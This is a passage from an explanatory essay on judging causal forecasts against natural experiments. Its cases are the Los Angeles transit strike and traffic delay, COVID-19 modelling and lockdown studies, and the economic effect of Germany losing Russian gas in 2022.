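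Delay jumped by 0.194 minutes per mile (standard error 0.041), a 47% increase over the pre-strike average of 0.41. This added only about two minutes to a ten-mile freeway trip.

The increase was largest near the busiest transit lines. Delay rose by 90% on US-101, which runs alongside the Red Line subway, and by 29% on freeways that weren't near a major line. This pattern is good evidence that the strike caused the slowdown, but weaker evidence for Anderson's explanation, since even riders with average commutes would probably switch to the nearest freeway.

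The size of the jump in delay is better evidence for the explanation. Putting every transit rider in a car would add only about 1.6% to rush-hour traffic. If those cars spread out evenly, the factor of 3.7 would have to be about 24 to produce a 47% rise in delay, which is hard to believe.

The choice of outcome measure also mattered. The number of cars passing the detectors at rush hour fell by about 2% during the strike, because a jammed road carries fewer cars per hour. An AI advisor that correctly predicted worse jams but also predicted a rise in freeway traffic counts would have got the sign of the change in counts wrong.

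### Scoring the models

The table treats each predicted rise as a forecast of the strike's effect.

| Forecast | Rise in delay (minutes per mile) | Squared error | Distance from the estimate, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parry and Small's inputs | 0.025 | 0.0286 | 4.1 |
| Anderson's model, uniform delays | 0.032 | 0.0262 | 4.0 |
| Anderson's model, varied delays | 0.189 | below 0.0001 | 0.1 |

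The midpoint between 0.025 and 0.189 is 0.107. The estimate is 0.087 above it, or 2.1 standard errors, so the higher forecast scores better. If chance were the only source of error, there would be about a 2% probability that the 5% figure was really closer.

Bias could also reverse the ranking, but only if it accounted for 0.087 of the 0.194, or 45% of the measured jump. Anderson ran two checks that suggest how large the bias might be. First, he looked for a jump on the same date on freeways in neighbouring Orange and Ventura counties, at least ten miles from the area the authority served. Delay there rose by 0.024 minutes per mile, or 12%. Second, because the strike had begun just after the Columbus Day weekend, he looked for a jump in Los Angeles just after the same weekend in 2004, when there was no strike. Delay rose by 0.060 minutes per mile, or 14%.

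Neither rise is statistically distinguishable from zero, and Anderson later described both tests in ACCESS Magazine as finding no effects. That description is a bit too strong. If traffic really does jump by 0.060 after Columbus Day, the strike's effect is 0.134, which is still on the side of the midpoint that favors Anderson's model, but only by 0.027. Because the correction is itself noisy, the standard error grows to about 0.059, and the probability that the ranking is wrong rises to roughly one in three. That probability is probably too high, since a seasonal increase wouldn't explain why delays rose so much more beside the subway. But the case for Anderson's model over the 5% figure depends on treating most of the 2004 jump as noise.

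Simply comparing average delay before and during the strike would have been much less accurate. When Anderson did this for freeways in neighbouring counties, which the strike didn't affect, delay appeared to rise by 32% because traffic was getting heavier anyway as Thanksgiving approached.

The near-perfect match between 0.189 and 0.194 also slightly overstates the model's accuracy. In percentage terms, the model predicted a 38% increase in delay, while the estimated increase on the freeways was 47%. The forecast and the estimate cover somewhat different sets of roads. The model starts from an average delay that includes city streets as well as freeways, while the detectors cover only freeways, where delays were lower to begin with.

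### A prediction made afterwards

None of these numbers was a forecast in the ordinary sense, because Anderson published the model and the estimate together, more than nine years after the strike. Readers can't tell whether the result influenced the model. Newspapers had reported heavy traffic at the time, and a 2006 study had already found that morning speeds fell by up to 37% on stretches of three freeways near rail lines. Anderson also used local freeway speeds from days when transit was running to set the severity of the worst delays in the model. He therefore didn't fit the model to the strike itself, but a forecaster without such detailed data could not have made the same prediction.

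The model's prediction also depends heavily on its assumptions. Changing those about trip length, the value of time and how much people dislike delays moves the predicted rise from 38% to between 11% and 49%. If a third of bus riders can't switch to driving because they have no car, the prediction falls to 29%. Anderson acknowledges that nobody could predict the size of the effect accurately without more data or a natural experiment.

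The ranking of the forecasts is much more robust than the close match. Any forecast between 0.025 and 0.363 is closer to the estimate than the 5% figure is, and every version of the varied model that Anderson tried gives a forecast in that range. The strike therefore supports the claim that riders come disproportionately from crowded roads, but the match to within 0.005 adds little further support.

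The comparison is also unfair to Parry and Small, who designed their model for small changes in fares, not to forecast a shutdown. Their working paper came out in July 2007, well after the strike, and it was Anderson who used their inputs to calculate a 5% effect for the whole system. Parry and Small found that lowering fares further would do more good than harm in nine of the twelve combinations of city, type of transit and time of day they studied. At rush hour, one of the main reasons was that it would reduce road congestion. If Anderson is right, their case for subsidies in Los Angeles is stronger.

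Like some other famous shocks, the Los Angeles strike can't cleanly test today's AI advisors. Slides on MIT OpenCourseWare show that lecturers were still teaching the case in autumn 2025, including the question of which highways the riders would otherwise have driven on. A forecast published before a shock would be a fairer test, and economists published some before Germany lost its Russian gas in 2022.

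The case is still useful for questioning an advisor because the mistake it exposes is easy to repeat. Anderson points out that home insulation programmes should appeal most to households with the highest energy bills, and electric car subsidies to people who drive the most. An advisor who multiplies the number of participants by an average saving would therefore underestimate the programme's effect.

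### Closed for five weeks or closed for good

A government deciding whether to fund transit wants to know the long-term effects. If a closure were permanent, people could move closer to work, share rides, work from home or leave the city, and some of the extra congestion would disappear.

The strike provides little evidence about whether drivers adapted. Delays kept rising while it lasted, by about 0.003 minutes per mile each day, but they rose at about the same rate in the same weeks of 2004, when the buses were running, so the rise may not mean that drivers failed to adapt.

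Anderson therefore estimated the long-run effect indirectly, from how much people eventually cut their driving when fuel prices rise and from how they responded to London's congestion charge. The fuel price evidence implies that a 1% rise in the total cost of travel, including time, reduces driving by between 0.67% and 1.5%, and the London evidence implies a 2% reduction. For reductions of 0.67%, 1.5% and 2%, the lasting rise in delay on an average freeway would be 62%, 49% and 45% of the immediate rise, respectively. These figures are based on the assumptions that city streets slow down as much as freeways and that time in traffic counts as 1.8 times ordinary time. Without those assumptions, between 75% and 85% of the effect remains.

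He estimates the short-run benefit at $1.2 billion to $4.1 billion a year and concludes that the long-run benefit is probably at least half of that. He also argues that this may be too cautious, since some riders without cars would buy them if transit closed for good. Migration out of Los Angeles probably wouldn't reduce the benefit much. It would cut even the lowest estimate by a fifth only if people were so sensitive to costs that a 10% rise in rents would drive out 80% of the population.

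This seems a reasonable argument for his policy conclusion. Even at 45% of the measured jump, the lasting effect would be more than three times the earlier 5% figure. But the smaller long-run effect can change which forecast is closer. At 62%, the long-run effect is 0.120, which is still closer to the forecast of 0.189 than to 0.025. At 49% it is 0.095, which is below the midpoint, so the forecast of 0.025 is closer. The ranking of two advisors who gave these forecasts could therefore depend on whether the client asked about five weeks or twenty years. The long-run figures are also causal forecasts themselves, and we can't use the strike to check them.

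The strike also can't be used to score forecasts about small changes to the network. Anderson acknowledges in ACCESS Magazine that closing the whole system doesn't show what one new subway line would do. Partial closures are more useful for that. In *The congestion relief benefit of public transit*, Adler, Liberini and colleagues (2021) used hourly records of how far service fell during strikes in Rome to relate travel times to the size of the cut.

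### Strikes in other cities

Anderson warned that the numbers wouldn't apply to places with less traffic, and a later study of Rotterdam, where congestion is mild, supports this. In *Does public transit reduce car travel externalities?*, Adler and van Ommeren (2016) found that citywide strikes added only 0.017 minutes per kilometre to travel times on the ring road. That is about 0.027 minutes per mile, a seventh of the Los Angeles effect and almost exactly what Parry and Small's inputs imply for Los Angeles. But travel times rose substantially on inner-city roads, which an analyst with only freeway detectors would have missed.

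The result is consistent with Anderson's mechanism, because transit riders can't come from badly jammed highways in a place that has few of them. It is still a problem for an advisor that concluded from the Los Angeles strike that transit strikes in general raise highway delays by half.

A London strike tested a different pair of models. If commuters already take their best route to work, a two-day disruption should change nothing once it ends, but if many have never looked for a better route, being forced to try one might change their habits. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) studied a 48-hour strike on the Underground in February 2014, which closed 171 of 270 stations for at least part of the time. They used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular morning commuters, and difference-in-differences to compare those whose journeys the strike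 disrupted with the rest.

Some commuters kept their new routes. Among those who had made the same journey every morning before the strike, the share who had switched by the end of the following week was 1.2 to 5.4 percentage points higher in the disrupted group, depending on how the researchers defined disruption. They prefer the definition that gives 5.4 points, which counts anyone who departed from their usual journey during the strike. But departing from it was partly a choice, and people who readily change route in a strike may also be readier to change at other times, which would inflate the estimate. Counting only those whose usual station closed is closer to a natural experiment and gives 2.6 points. That estimate is probably too low, because it treats people who lost only a connecting station as undisrupted.

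Larcom and colleagues think the reason is poor information. The Underground map distorts distances, and disrupted commuters were generally more likely to switch in areas where it distorts them more. This also supports the idea that if the closure had been permanent, commuters in Los Angeles would have found alternatives they had never considered while the buses ran.

An advisor asked about a two-day closure would be wrong to count only two days of effects. In London, disrupted commuters lost about 4.5 minutes each way during the strike and saved about 20 seconds each way on average afterwards. At that rate, they would recover the lost time after 27 working days. Larcom and colleagues conclude that the strike made the network more efficient, assuming that commuters keep their new routes for four years, but their records cover only six working days after the strike.

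## The COVID-19 pandemic

The Los Angeles strike stopped one service in one county while traffic in nearby counties carried on much as usual, whereas the pandemic changed work, schooling, shopping and travel almost everywhere within a few weeks. Predictions of what would happen in 2020 are easy to score, but people still argue about whether the most famous predictions of a single cause's effect were right. All the forecasters in this case were human, since today's AI models have the outcome in their training data.

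### Predicting trends

The psychologist Igor Grossmann founded a group in 2020 to find out how well social scientists could predict social change. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports on two tournaments in which teams forecast up to 12 monthly measures for the United States, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and bias against Asian Americans. The organisers chose topics that existing theories linked to disease or isolation, gave every team the same 39 months of past data, and registered the forecasts publicly.

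In the first tournament, 86 teams made 359 forecasts for May 2020 to April 2021. The organisers compared these with forecasts from 802 members of the public and with three mechanical rules: the historical average, a random walk (the latest value plus changes like those seen in the past) and a straight-line trend. The teams were significantly more accurate than all three rules on only one of the 12 measures, stereotypes about gender and careers. They beat the public on four measures, but not overall.

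A second tournament began six months later with 120 teams and 546 forecasts. The teams beat all three rules on five measures, but a straight-line forecast did clearly better than they did on political polarisation. Against the average of the three rules, an easier test, the teams won on only three measures in the first tournament and seven in the second.

Many teams seem to have stayed close to the last data they had seen. Several measures moved sharply in the first six months of the pandemic and then drifted back, and the teams' errors were larger for those six months than for the next six. Newer data helped teams that entered both tournaments, whose errors for November to April were about a fifth smaller when they forecast those months in the autumn rather than the spring. Teams that used past data did better than teams that relied on theory or intuition alone, but teams that considered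 counterfactuals did no better than teams that didn't.

The tournament scored predictions of trends, not of causal effects, so this result doesn't show that causal reasoning is useless. A team that correctly believed isolation would lower life satisfaction by 0.2 points would still score badly if something else raised it by 0.3 (invented figures). Something like this may have happened with racial bias. The organisers speculate that the movement after George Floyd's death changed how predictable attitudes towards African Americans were.

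To score the effects, researchers would need to know how Americans would have felt and voted in 2020 without the virus. They could extend the earlier trend, as the straight-line rule does, but the gap between that line and the real data would include the effects of the protests and the presidential election as well as the pandemic. Difference-in-differences could remove those other influences if there were a comparable group of Americans who had escaped the pandemic, but there was no such group.

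### Report 9

Epidemic modellers made causal forecasts. On March 16, 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Report 9*, with projections for Great Britain and the United States. They simulated individual people in households, schools and workplaces laid out to match census data. In the main version of the model, each infected person initially infected 2.4 others on average, and 0.9% of infected people died.

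The team represented each measure as a change in people's contacts. For example, it assumed that social distancing of the whole population would cut contacts at work by 25% and contacts outside home, school and work by 75%, and would raise contacts at home by 25%. The model calculated how a given change in contacts would affect infections and deaths, but it couldn't predict how much a government order would change contacts.

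The table gives the main projections for Great Britain. The ranges in the last three rows depend on the number of new intensive-care cases that triggers distancing and any school closures.

| Scenario | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behavior | 510,000 |
| Three months of case isolation and household quarantine, with distancing for over-70s a month longer | about 250,000 |
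| Two years of isolation and quarantine, with general distancing switched on and off | 85,000 to 98,000 |
| Two years of isolation, with distancing and school and university closures switched on and off | 12,000 to 53,000 |
| All four measures over two years | 8,700 to 39,000 |

Each causal forecast is the difference between two rows. For instance, three months of measures would save about 260,000 lives compared with doing nothing. Neither scenario happened, so nobody can check the difference.

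Ferguson and colleagues called the scenario in the first row unlikely and wrote that people would very probably change their behavior even if governments did nothing. It is therefore the wrong counterfactual for a lockdown. If the British government hadn't ordered people to stay at home on March 23, many would have done so anyway, out of fear or because officials had advised it. Subtracting the actual deaths from 510,000 credits the order with preventing deaths that this voluntary caution would have prevented anyway.

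Neil Ferguson defended the scenario in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). He said modellers routinely include a case without intervention because they can't otherwise quantify the benefit of acting. The team left out voluntary caution because nobody had a validated model of it. He thinks 510,000 deaths was probably too low for a country that did nothing, since the assumed death rate relied on hospitals being able to treat people. The two omissions, voluntary caution and overwhelmed hospitals, bias the estimate in opposite directions, and no data can show which bias is larger.

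Whether closing schools reduced deaths in the model depended on the rest of the plan. Adding school and university closures to the three-month package reduced peak demand for intensive care further, but the reduction in deaths shrank from about 49% to about 30%, because fewer people were infected during the three months and more were left to catch the virus when the measures ended. In the two-year scenarios, which kept measures available until a vaccine might arrive, closing schools saved tens of thousands of lives. An advisor asked only "Will closing schools reduce deaths?" could have used this model to support either answer.

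### The dispute over whether the model failed

Critics often compare the projections with the deaths that followed. The Daily Economy's *Imperial College Predicted Catastrophe in Every Country on Earth* (2021) compared three scenarios per country, from a later Imperial model that covered many countries, with the death toll a year later. It concluded that no country came close to clearly validating the model.

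Another article, The Daily Economy's *The Failure of Imperial College Modeling Is Far Worse than We Knew*, objects to how the team supported that model. The team had noted that its do-nothing totals for Britain and the United States closely matched those in Report 9. The objection is a good one. Ferguson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that his group kept assumptions such as disease severity as consistent as possible across its models. Agreement between the models is a useful check on the code, but it doesn't show whether the shared assumptions are right.

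Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* quotes Graeme Ackland, an Edinburgh professor whose team independently reanalysed Report 9. Ackland called the model "remarkably accurate" because infections fell during lockdown and rose again afterwards. A reader responding to the BMJ study, *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, called this verdict "generous to the point of re-writing history". The reader complained that the 510,000 figure had pushed governments towards suppressing the virus rather than focusing on protecting the vulnerable.

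Neither side's favourite evidence is very strong. Actual deaths can't refute a projection for a country that does nothing, because no such country was observed. Comparing them with the scenarios that included measures is fairer, but only where a government took roughly the measures a scenario assumed, at roughly the same time. Ackland's evidence is weak because any model in which contact spreads disease predicts that infections will fall when people stay at home, whether or not the law requires it.

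The scenarios with measures do allow a rough check. The team projected between 5,600 and 48,000 deaths in Great Britain over two years with all four measures, across all its assumptions about how fast the virus spread. Figures in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report* imply that about 48,000 people died in England alone by July 1, 2020. Ferguson accepts that the suppression scenarios underestimated first-wave deaths, and says this was because Britain began suppressing the virus later than in any of them.

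If that's right, much of the error on deaths came from assuming the wrong start date, and is weak evidence of whether the model got the effects of the measures right. The error on intensive care is more informative. A late start should have made the real peak higher than in the scenarios, but Ferguson says the scenarios overestimated it. Patients spent less time in intensive care than the ten days the team had assumed. The team had also assumed that every severely ill person would go to hospital, but many died in care homes and more than 3,000 died in private homes.

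Ferguson argues that these errors did not change the main conclusion that the three-month approach would overwhelm hospitals. The projected peak was eight times the number of available critical-care beds, so the conclusion could hold even if the model was far off on the length of hospital stays. But the projection left out people's spontaneous caution, and nobody knows how much that would have lowered the peak. The model clearly got some things wrong, but the pandemic provides no good test of its most important causal forecast.

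### The 2025 reassessment

According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (November 2025), modelling indicates that a mandatory lockdown a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 (48%) fewer deaths in England by July 1, 2020.

GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson's objection that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as historical fact. Ferguson's team produced both the modelling and Report 9, so researchers shouldn't use the 23,000 figure to check the report's forecast, though the figure may still be correct.

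The figure also depends on how people behaved in the disputed week. In another 2023 statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Ferguson estimated that the epidemic was doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March. If it had kept doubling every four days until the lockdown, the week's delay would have multiplied infections by about 3.4, and locking down a week earlier would have prevented roughly 70% of the deaths. A reduction of 48% corresponds to a doubling time of about a week.

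The calculation is rough, but a plausible explanation for the difference is that the epidemic had already begun to slow before March 23. On March 16, the government had advised people to isolate if ill, quarantine with their households and keep their distance from others. The inquiry itself says that if restrictions had come sooner, the mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. The more people had already changed their behavior in response to advice or fear, the smaller the additional effect of the law would have been.

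### Several measures at once

English schools closed from March 23, the day the lockdown began, so an analyst who looks for a change in infections after that date can at best estimate their combined effect. Suppose one advisor had forecast that closing schools would cut infections by 30% and the rest of the lockdown by 10%, while another had forecast 10% and 30%. Both would get the same score because they forecast the same combined effect, but they would give very different advice about whether to reopen schools first.

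Better data on infections wouldn't solve this problem of bundled treatments, which is separate from noise. The analyst needs places or times in which some measures were in force without the others, and there were few of those in spring 2020. Ferguson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that nearly every other European country closed its schools too, although Sweden closed only secondary schools and the Netherlands initially kept schools open for pupils taking exams.

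England's second lockdown, in November 2020, looks like a more promising test of the effect of closing schools, because schools stayed open. The reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, fell below 1, but not to the 0.6 to 0.7 of the first lockdown. However, schools weren't the only difference between the two lockdowns. By November, schools and other public places had spent heavily on making themselves safer, which would reduce the effect of closing them. The more transmissible Alpha variant was also spreading, which would make the second lockdown look weaker regardless of whether schools were open.

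Ferguson thinks closing primary schools probably had a limited effect and closing secondary schools and universities probably mattered more. He may well be right, but three and a half years after the closures, he still described the effect as hard to assess. An AI advisor's forecast about school closures alone would be just as hard to score.

### Businesses on either side of a border

The United States offered a better comparison because states and counties issued stay-at-home orders on different dates, and some never issued one. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used these differences to separate the effect of the orders from that of voluntary caution.

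The two economists used location data from almost 45 million phones to count customer visits to 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries. Between the start of March and the middle of April, visits fell by about 60%. Much of the fall came before most of the orders. Businesses under an order had far fewer visits, and in a simple analysis that follows each business over time, the estimated effect of an order is a drop of about 51%.

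That estimate is misleading because officials issued orders when the virus was spreading, and the spread also frightened customers. It has the same flaw as a conditional forecast. Controlling for the number of local deaths lowers the estimate only to about 42%, since deaths are an imperfect measure of how afraid people were.

Goolsbee and Syverson therefore compared businesses in the same week and the same commuting zone, an area within which many people travel to work. The Quad Cities, for example, straddle the Illinois-Iowa border. Moline and Rock Island, in Illinois, were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, in Iowa, never were. People on both sides presumably heard similar news and had similar fears, so a difference in visits is much more likely to be due to the order.

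With this comparison, the estimated effect of an order shrinks to a 7% drop in visits. The estimate was almost the same in areas where one side never had an order as in areas where the orders differed only in timing. In *Research update drivers of economic decline*, Goolsbee and Syverson found similar effects later in the pandemic. Lifting orders in the summer of 2020 raised visits by about 7.7%, and new orders or advisories in the autumn and winter lowered them by about 8.9%.

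A forecast would have to state what the 7% is a percentage of. Goolsbee and Syverson describe the orders as explaining about 7 percentage points of the 60-point fall. But they estimate that an order made visits 7% lower than they would otherwise have been. If a town with an order kept 40 of every 100 visits, it would have kept about 43 without the order. The order would then account for about 3 points of the fall, measured against normal traffic.

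Still, the estimate is precise enough to score advisors. Suppose one advisor had forecast that an order would reduce visits by 5% and another had forecast 20%. On the logarithmic scale that Goolsbee and Syverson use, the estimate is closer to the 5% forecast and more than five standard errors from the midpoint between the two. Chance error is very unlikely to have reversed the ranking, so anyone disputing it would have to argue that the comparison is biased.

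Other patterns support the idea that people acted out of fear. Visits fell by more than 70% at the busiest fifth of businesses within each industry and state, but by only about 45% at the quietest fifth, as customers avoided crowds. Visits also fell more where more people had died, even within the same commuting zone.

The overall effect was small, but the effects on particular businesses were large. Restrictions on restaurants and bars cut visits to them by more than a quarter and increased visits to food shops by about as much or slightly more. An advisor that correctly predicted little change in a town's total visits could therefore still have been badly wrong about visits to its restaurants.

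### What the border comparison misses

An order can affect people who don't have to obey it. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* notes that households might treat a lockdown as a signal of how severe the outbreak is. If the Illinois order also alarmed people in Davenport, visits would fall on both sides of the river. Comparing the two sides would then cancel out that part of the order's effect and misattribute it to voluntary caution.

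Customers and workers also cross borders. If people in Moline had gone to Davenport to shop, the gap between the two sides would exaggerate the order's effect on total visits. Goolsbee and Syverson checked for this and found no increase in how far customers travelled. But a lockdown can also keep people from crossing the border to places where they used to work or shop.

Guaitoli and Tochev (2022), in *Do localised lockdowns cause labour market externalities?*, found this effect in employment data. They estimate that lost commuting and shopping across county lines accounted for 10% to 15% of the fall in US employment at its worst, and for about a quarter of the total effect of lockdowns on jobs. They find that researchers who ignore these spillovers overestimate the effect of a county's own restrictions on its jobs and underestimate the combined effect of all the restrictions. Goolsbee and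 Syverson measured visits rather than jobs, but if Davenport's shops lost their Illinois customers, the gap between the two sides of the border would understate the effect of the restrictions.

A county asking an advisor whether to issue an order alone mostly wants to know what will happen to its own businesses, and the border comparison comes close to measuring that. The comparison is less useful for advising a national government on what would happen if every county locked down, because no town nearby would be open for comparison.

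Neither study measured infections, so neither can show whether lockdowns were worthwhile. Syverson, who co-wrote the border study, told Chicago Booth, the business school where he and his coauthor worked, that their result doesn't imply that lockdowns are ineffective. He argued that people take precautions until the inconvenience outweighs the benefit to themselves, and that they don't fully consider the harm of infecting others. On that view, a government can have good reason to restrict contact further even when most people are already being careful.

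## Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022

Economists argued in public for months about what would happen if Germany lost its Russian gas before Russia cut it off in the summer of 2022. Their forecasts of the lost output ranged from 0.5% to 12%. Anderson, by contrast, published his model of Los Angeles traffic nine years after the strike.

### The rival forecasts

When Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, Germany was getting about 55% of its gas from Russia, and its government had to decide whether to keep buying it. On March 7, after ten days' work, nine economists published *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee et al., 2022). They forecast that losing Russian energy would lower German output by between 0.5% and 3% in the short run. The forecast covered both a German embargo and a Russian cutoff.

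*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) describes the quarrel that followed. On television on March 27, Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that "don't really work". Four days later, the head of the chemicals company BASF asked in a newspaper interview whether Germans knowingly wanted to destroy their entire economy. The head of an industry-funded think tank warned of 2.5 to 3 million more unemployed. The government kept buying Russian gas.

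Russia then decided the matter by cutting off the gas. In June it reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, to 40%, and later to about 20%. It stopped the flow on August 31, and explosions destroyed the pipeline four weeks later.

Moll and Schularick, who co-wrote the March forecast, give its range as 1% to 3% in their retrospective with Zachmann, and contrast it with losses of 6% to 12% in studies paid for by trade unions and business associations. The 12% figure came from the consultancy Prognos and from the economist Tom Krebs, who was sponsored by the trade union federation. Krebs gave it as the top of a range. *Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports* (Krebs 2022), first dated June 23, estimates that a gas embargo starting in May would cost 3.2% to 8% of GDP in lost production, and cites simulations in which weaker spending costs another 2%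 to 4%.

Some independent economists were also pessimistic. Krebs (2023), in *The Energy Crisis in Germany and the Design of a Resilient Energy System*, points out that the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and five research institutes that forecast jointly for the government had simulated large losses. In an April 2022 working paper published by IMFS, a Frankfurt research institute, members of the German Council of Economic Experts thought a complete stop could do as much damage as the financial crisis or the pandemic.

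| Forecaster | Loss of output | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Bachmann and colleagues | 0.5–3% | Immediate stop, leaving gas supply 30% short |
| Five institutes | about 8% | Worst case |
| Bundesbank | about 9% | Worst case |
| Krebs | 5–12% | Gas embargo from May 2022 |

The institutes' and the Bundesbank's figures are gaps in quarterly output five quarters into the crisis, so they aren't strictly comparable with a loss over the first year.

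### How much depends on substitution

Gas accounted for only about 1% of German spending, but much of industry depended on it. Pessimists feared that less gas would mean less glass, then fewer bottles, then less medicine. Bachmann and colleagues expected households to turn down the heating and firms to switch fuels or import the products that take the most gas to make. Even if a glass furnace could run only on gas, for example, Germany could still buy glass abroad.

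The simplest version of their argument treats the economy as one big factory:

Y = [a·G^((s−1)/s) + (1−a)]^(s/(s−1))

Y is output and G is the remaining gas, each as a share of its normal level. The parameter a is the share of gas in production, and s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other inputs can replace gas. The formula assumes that all other inputs, including labour, stay fully in use.

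Suppose a = 1%, a fifth of the gas disappears (G = 0.8) and substitution is very hard (s = 0.05).

1. The inner exponent is (0.05 − 1)/0.05 = −19.
2. 0.8 to the power −19 is about 69.4.
3. The bracket is 0.01 × 69.4 + 0.99, or about 1.684.
4. The outer exponent is −1/19, and 1.684 to that power is about 0.973.

Output falls by 2.7%. If substitution is impossible, it falls by 20%, the same proportion as gas. The formula is undefined at s = 0, but Y approaches G as s approaches zero. Moll and colleagues stress this contrast because it means that even a little flexibility prevents most of the damage.

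That is true of a 20% shortfall, but the March forecast assumed 30%. The table applies the formula to both, with a = 1%.

| Ease of substitution (s) | Loss with 20% less gas | Loss with 30% less gas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

With 30% less gas, the same s = 0.05 produces a loss close to the most pessimistic forecasts. Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues used s = 0.1 and got a loss of 2.3%, according to their 2024 revision of *What if?*, which preserves the original results. They considered 0.1 cautious because published estimates for industry and households were higher. In a more detailed model, with 40 countries and 30 industries trading with one another, the loss was 1% or less. The choice between 0.1 and 0.05 still greatly affects the estimated loss, and Krebs is right that recent history had no close precedent for measuring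 s.

The loss also depends on the share of gas, a. If a were 2%, which is closer to the figure for oil and so to the 2026 oil shock, the loss would be nearly 4.5% instead of 2.7%.

### What happened to gas and industry

In August 2022, shortly before Russian gas deliveries stopped completely, some of the same economists published the gas savings they expected. Moll and colleagues compare these with the actual change in gas use from July 2022 to March 2023, relative to the same months of 2019 to 2021.

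| Users | Expected saving | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 26% | 26% |
| Households and small businesses | 16% | 17% |
| Power stations | 45% | 2% |
| Total | 25% | 20% |

The forecasts for industry and households were very accurate. The forecast for power stations failed because French nuclear reactors were out of service and a drought reduced hydropower, so Europe needed its gas-fired plants.

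Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and paper fell by nearly 20%, but output in the rest of industry declined only slightly. The energy-intensive industries make up about 16% of industrial output, and manufacturing is about a quarter of the economy, so their direct loss was roughly 0.8% of GDP. If substitution had been impossible, all industrial output should have fallen by about 26%, as much as industry's gas use did. The small decline in the rest of industry is strong evidence against the cascade, partly because comparing industries within Germany doesn't require knowing how the whole economy would otherwise have done.

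Krebs disputes that industry saved gas mainly through substitution. He cites an analysis by the research institutes in which only a third of industry's gas saving came from switching fuels or using gas more efficiently, and two thirds came from producing less. The disagreement is partly about how to classify the same events. BASF cut ammonia production at its main German site and brought ammonia in from its plants abroad, including in the United States. The institutes count this as lost production, while Moll and colleagues count it as substitution through trade. Moll and colleagues' description is more useful for judging whether the damage would spread to BASF's customers, because the customers still got their ammonia.

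### The missing baseline

German GDP grew by nearly 2% in 2022 as a whole, fell by 0.4% in the fourth quarter and then hardly changed for most of 2023. The 0.4% fall doesn't show which forecast was right, because the March forecast was about the gap between Germany without Russian gas and the same Germany with it, and growth figures describe only the first. In early 2022, economists expected a strong recovery from the pandemic, so even zero growth would have been a loss compared with what they expected. Other European countries can't easily be used to estimate how Germany would have done with the gas, since a synthetic control needs countries that the shock spared.

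Moll and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but argue that it doesn't make a forecast of a 12% loss plausible. GDP growth over the period was close to zero, so for the cut-off to have reduced GDP by 12%, the economy would have had to grow by about 12% with the gas, which they call "clearly absurd". The highest forecast that Krebs mentions, made by the Bundesbank in December 2021, was for growth of more than 5% between spring 2022 and early 2023. Even measured against that forecast, the loss was only a little over 5%.

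Their other argument uses prices. If gas were a true bottleneck, buyers would bid up the price of what was left until gas took up a huge share of national spending. In a wide class of models, the economic loss is roughly the average of that share before and after the shock, multiplied by the fall in gas imports in logarithms. Bachmann and colleagues had assumed that the share would rise from 1.2% to 4.8%, an average of 3%. A 30% cut in imports is 0.36 in logarithms, so the loss is about 1%. For a 12% loss, the share would have to rise to about 70%, but it peaked at around 4%.

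The price argument covers only lost production. It doesn't rule out a recession in which frightened or poorer households spend less and firms lay people off, but the growth argument limits how large such a recession could have been.

Krebs estimates the missing baseline by taking the five institutes' joint forecast from spring 2022 as the path Germany would have followed without the crisis. He finds that output fell 4.3% short of that path. By the same method, the loss was 2.5% in the pandemic and 5.8% in the financial crisis. This is the pessimists' best response, because it compares output with an explicit counterfactual instead of just looking at a GDP chart.

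Bachmann and colleagues use the same joint forecast and arrive at 1.9%. Much of the difference comes from what the two estimates measure. According to the note on Krebs's table, the 4.3% is the gap in quarterly GDP one year after the crisis began. The 1.9% is the average gap over four quarters, and the gap had grown to 3% by the fourth. Krebs also starts in the second quarter of 2022, just after the invasion, while Bachmann and colleagues start in the third, when the gas was running out. Later revisions to GDP may explain some of the rest.

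The average is more appropriate for scoring the March forecast, because the forecast was for the cost over the first year. Krebs's own estimate of the cost is 100 billion euros, about 2.5% of Germany's 2022 output of a little under 4 trillion euros. That is also inside the forecast range.

Krebs uses the baseline to estimate the cost of the whole energy crisis, including high prices and the rise in interest rates that followed. He thinks 4.3% is too low, because the institutes already knew about the invasion when they made their forecast. Bachmann and colleagues use the baseline to estimate the effect of the cut-off alone, and regard their figure as an upper bound because it includes the effects of every other bad surprise after spring 2022. Both figures depend on trusting an ordinary economic forecast to within a percentage point or two, since neither comes from a natural experiment with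 an unexposed group.

The two main forecasts can be ranked without that much precision. The middle of the *What if?* range is 1.75% and the middle of Krebs's is 8.5%. The estimates of 1.9%, 3% and 4.3% are all closer to the first. Krebs's forecast would do better if judged by the low end of its range, 5%, since 4.3% is closer to that than to 3%, the high end of the *What if?* range.

The forecast of 2.5 to 3 million more unemployed was much less accurate. Unemployment rose by about 350,000 between the third quarter of 2022 and the end of 2023, and no plausible baseline could explain a difference that large.

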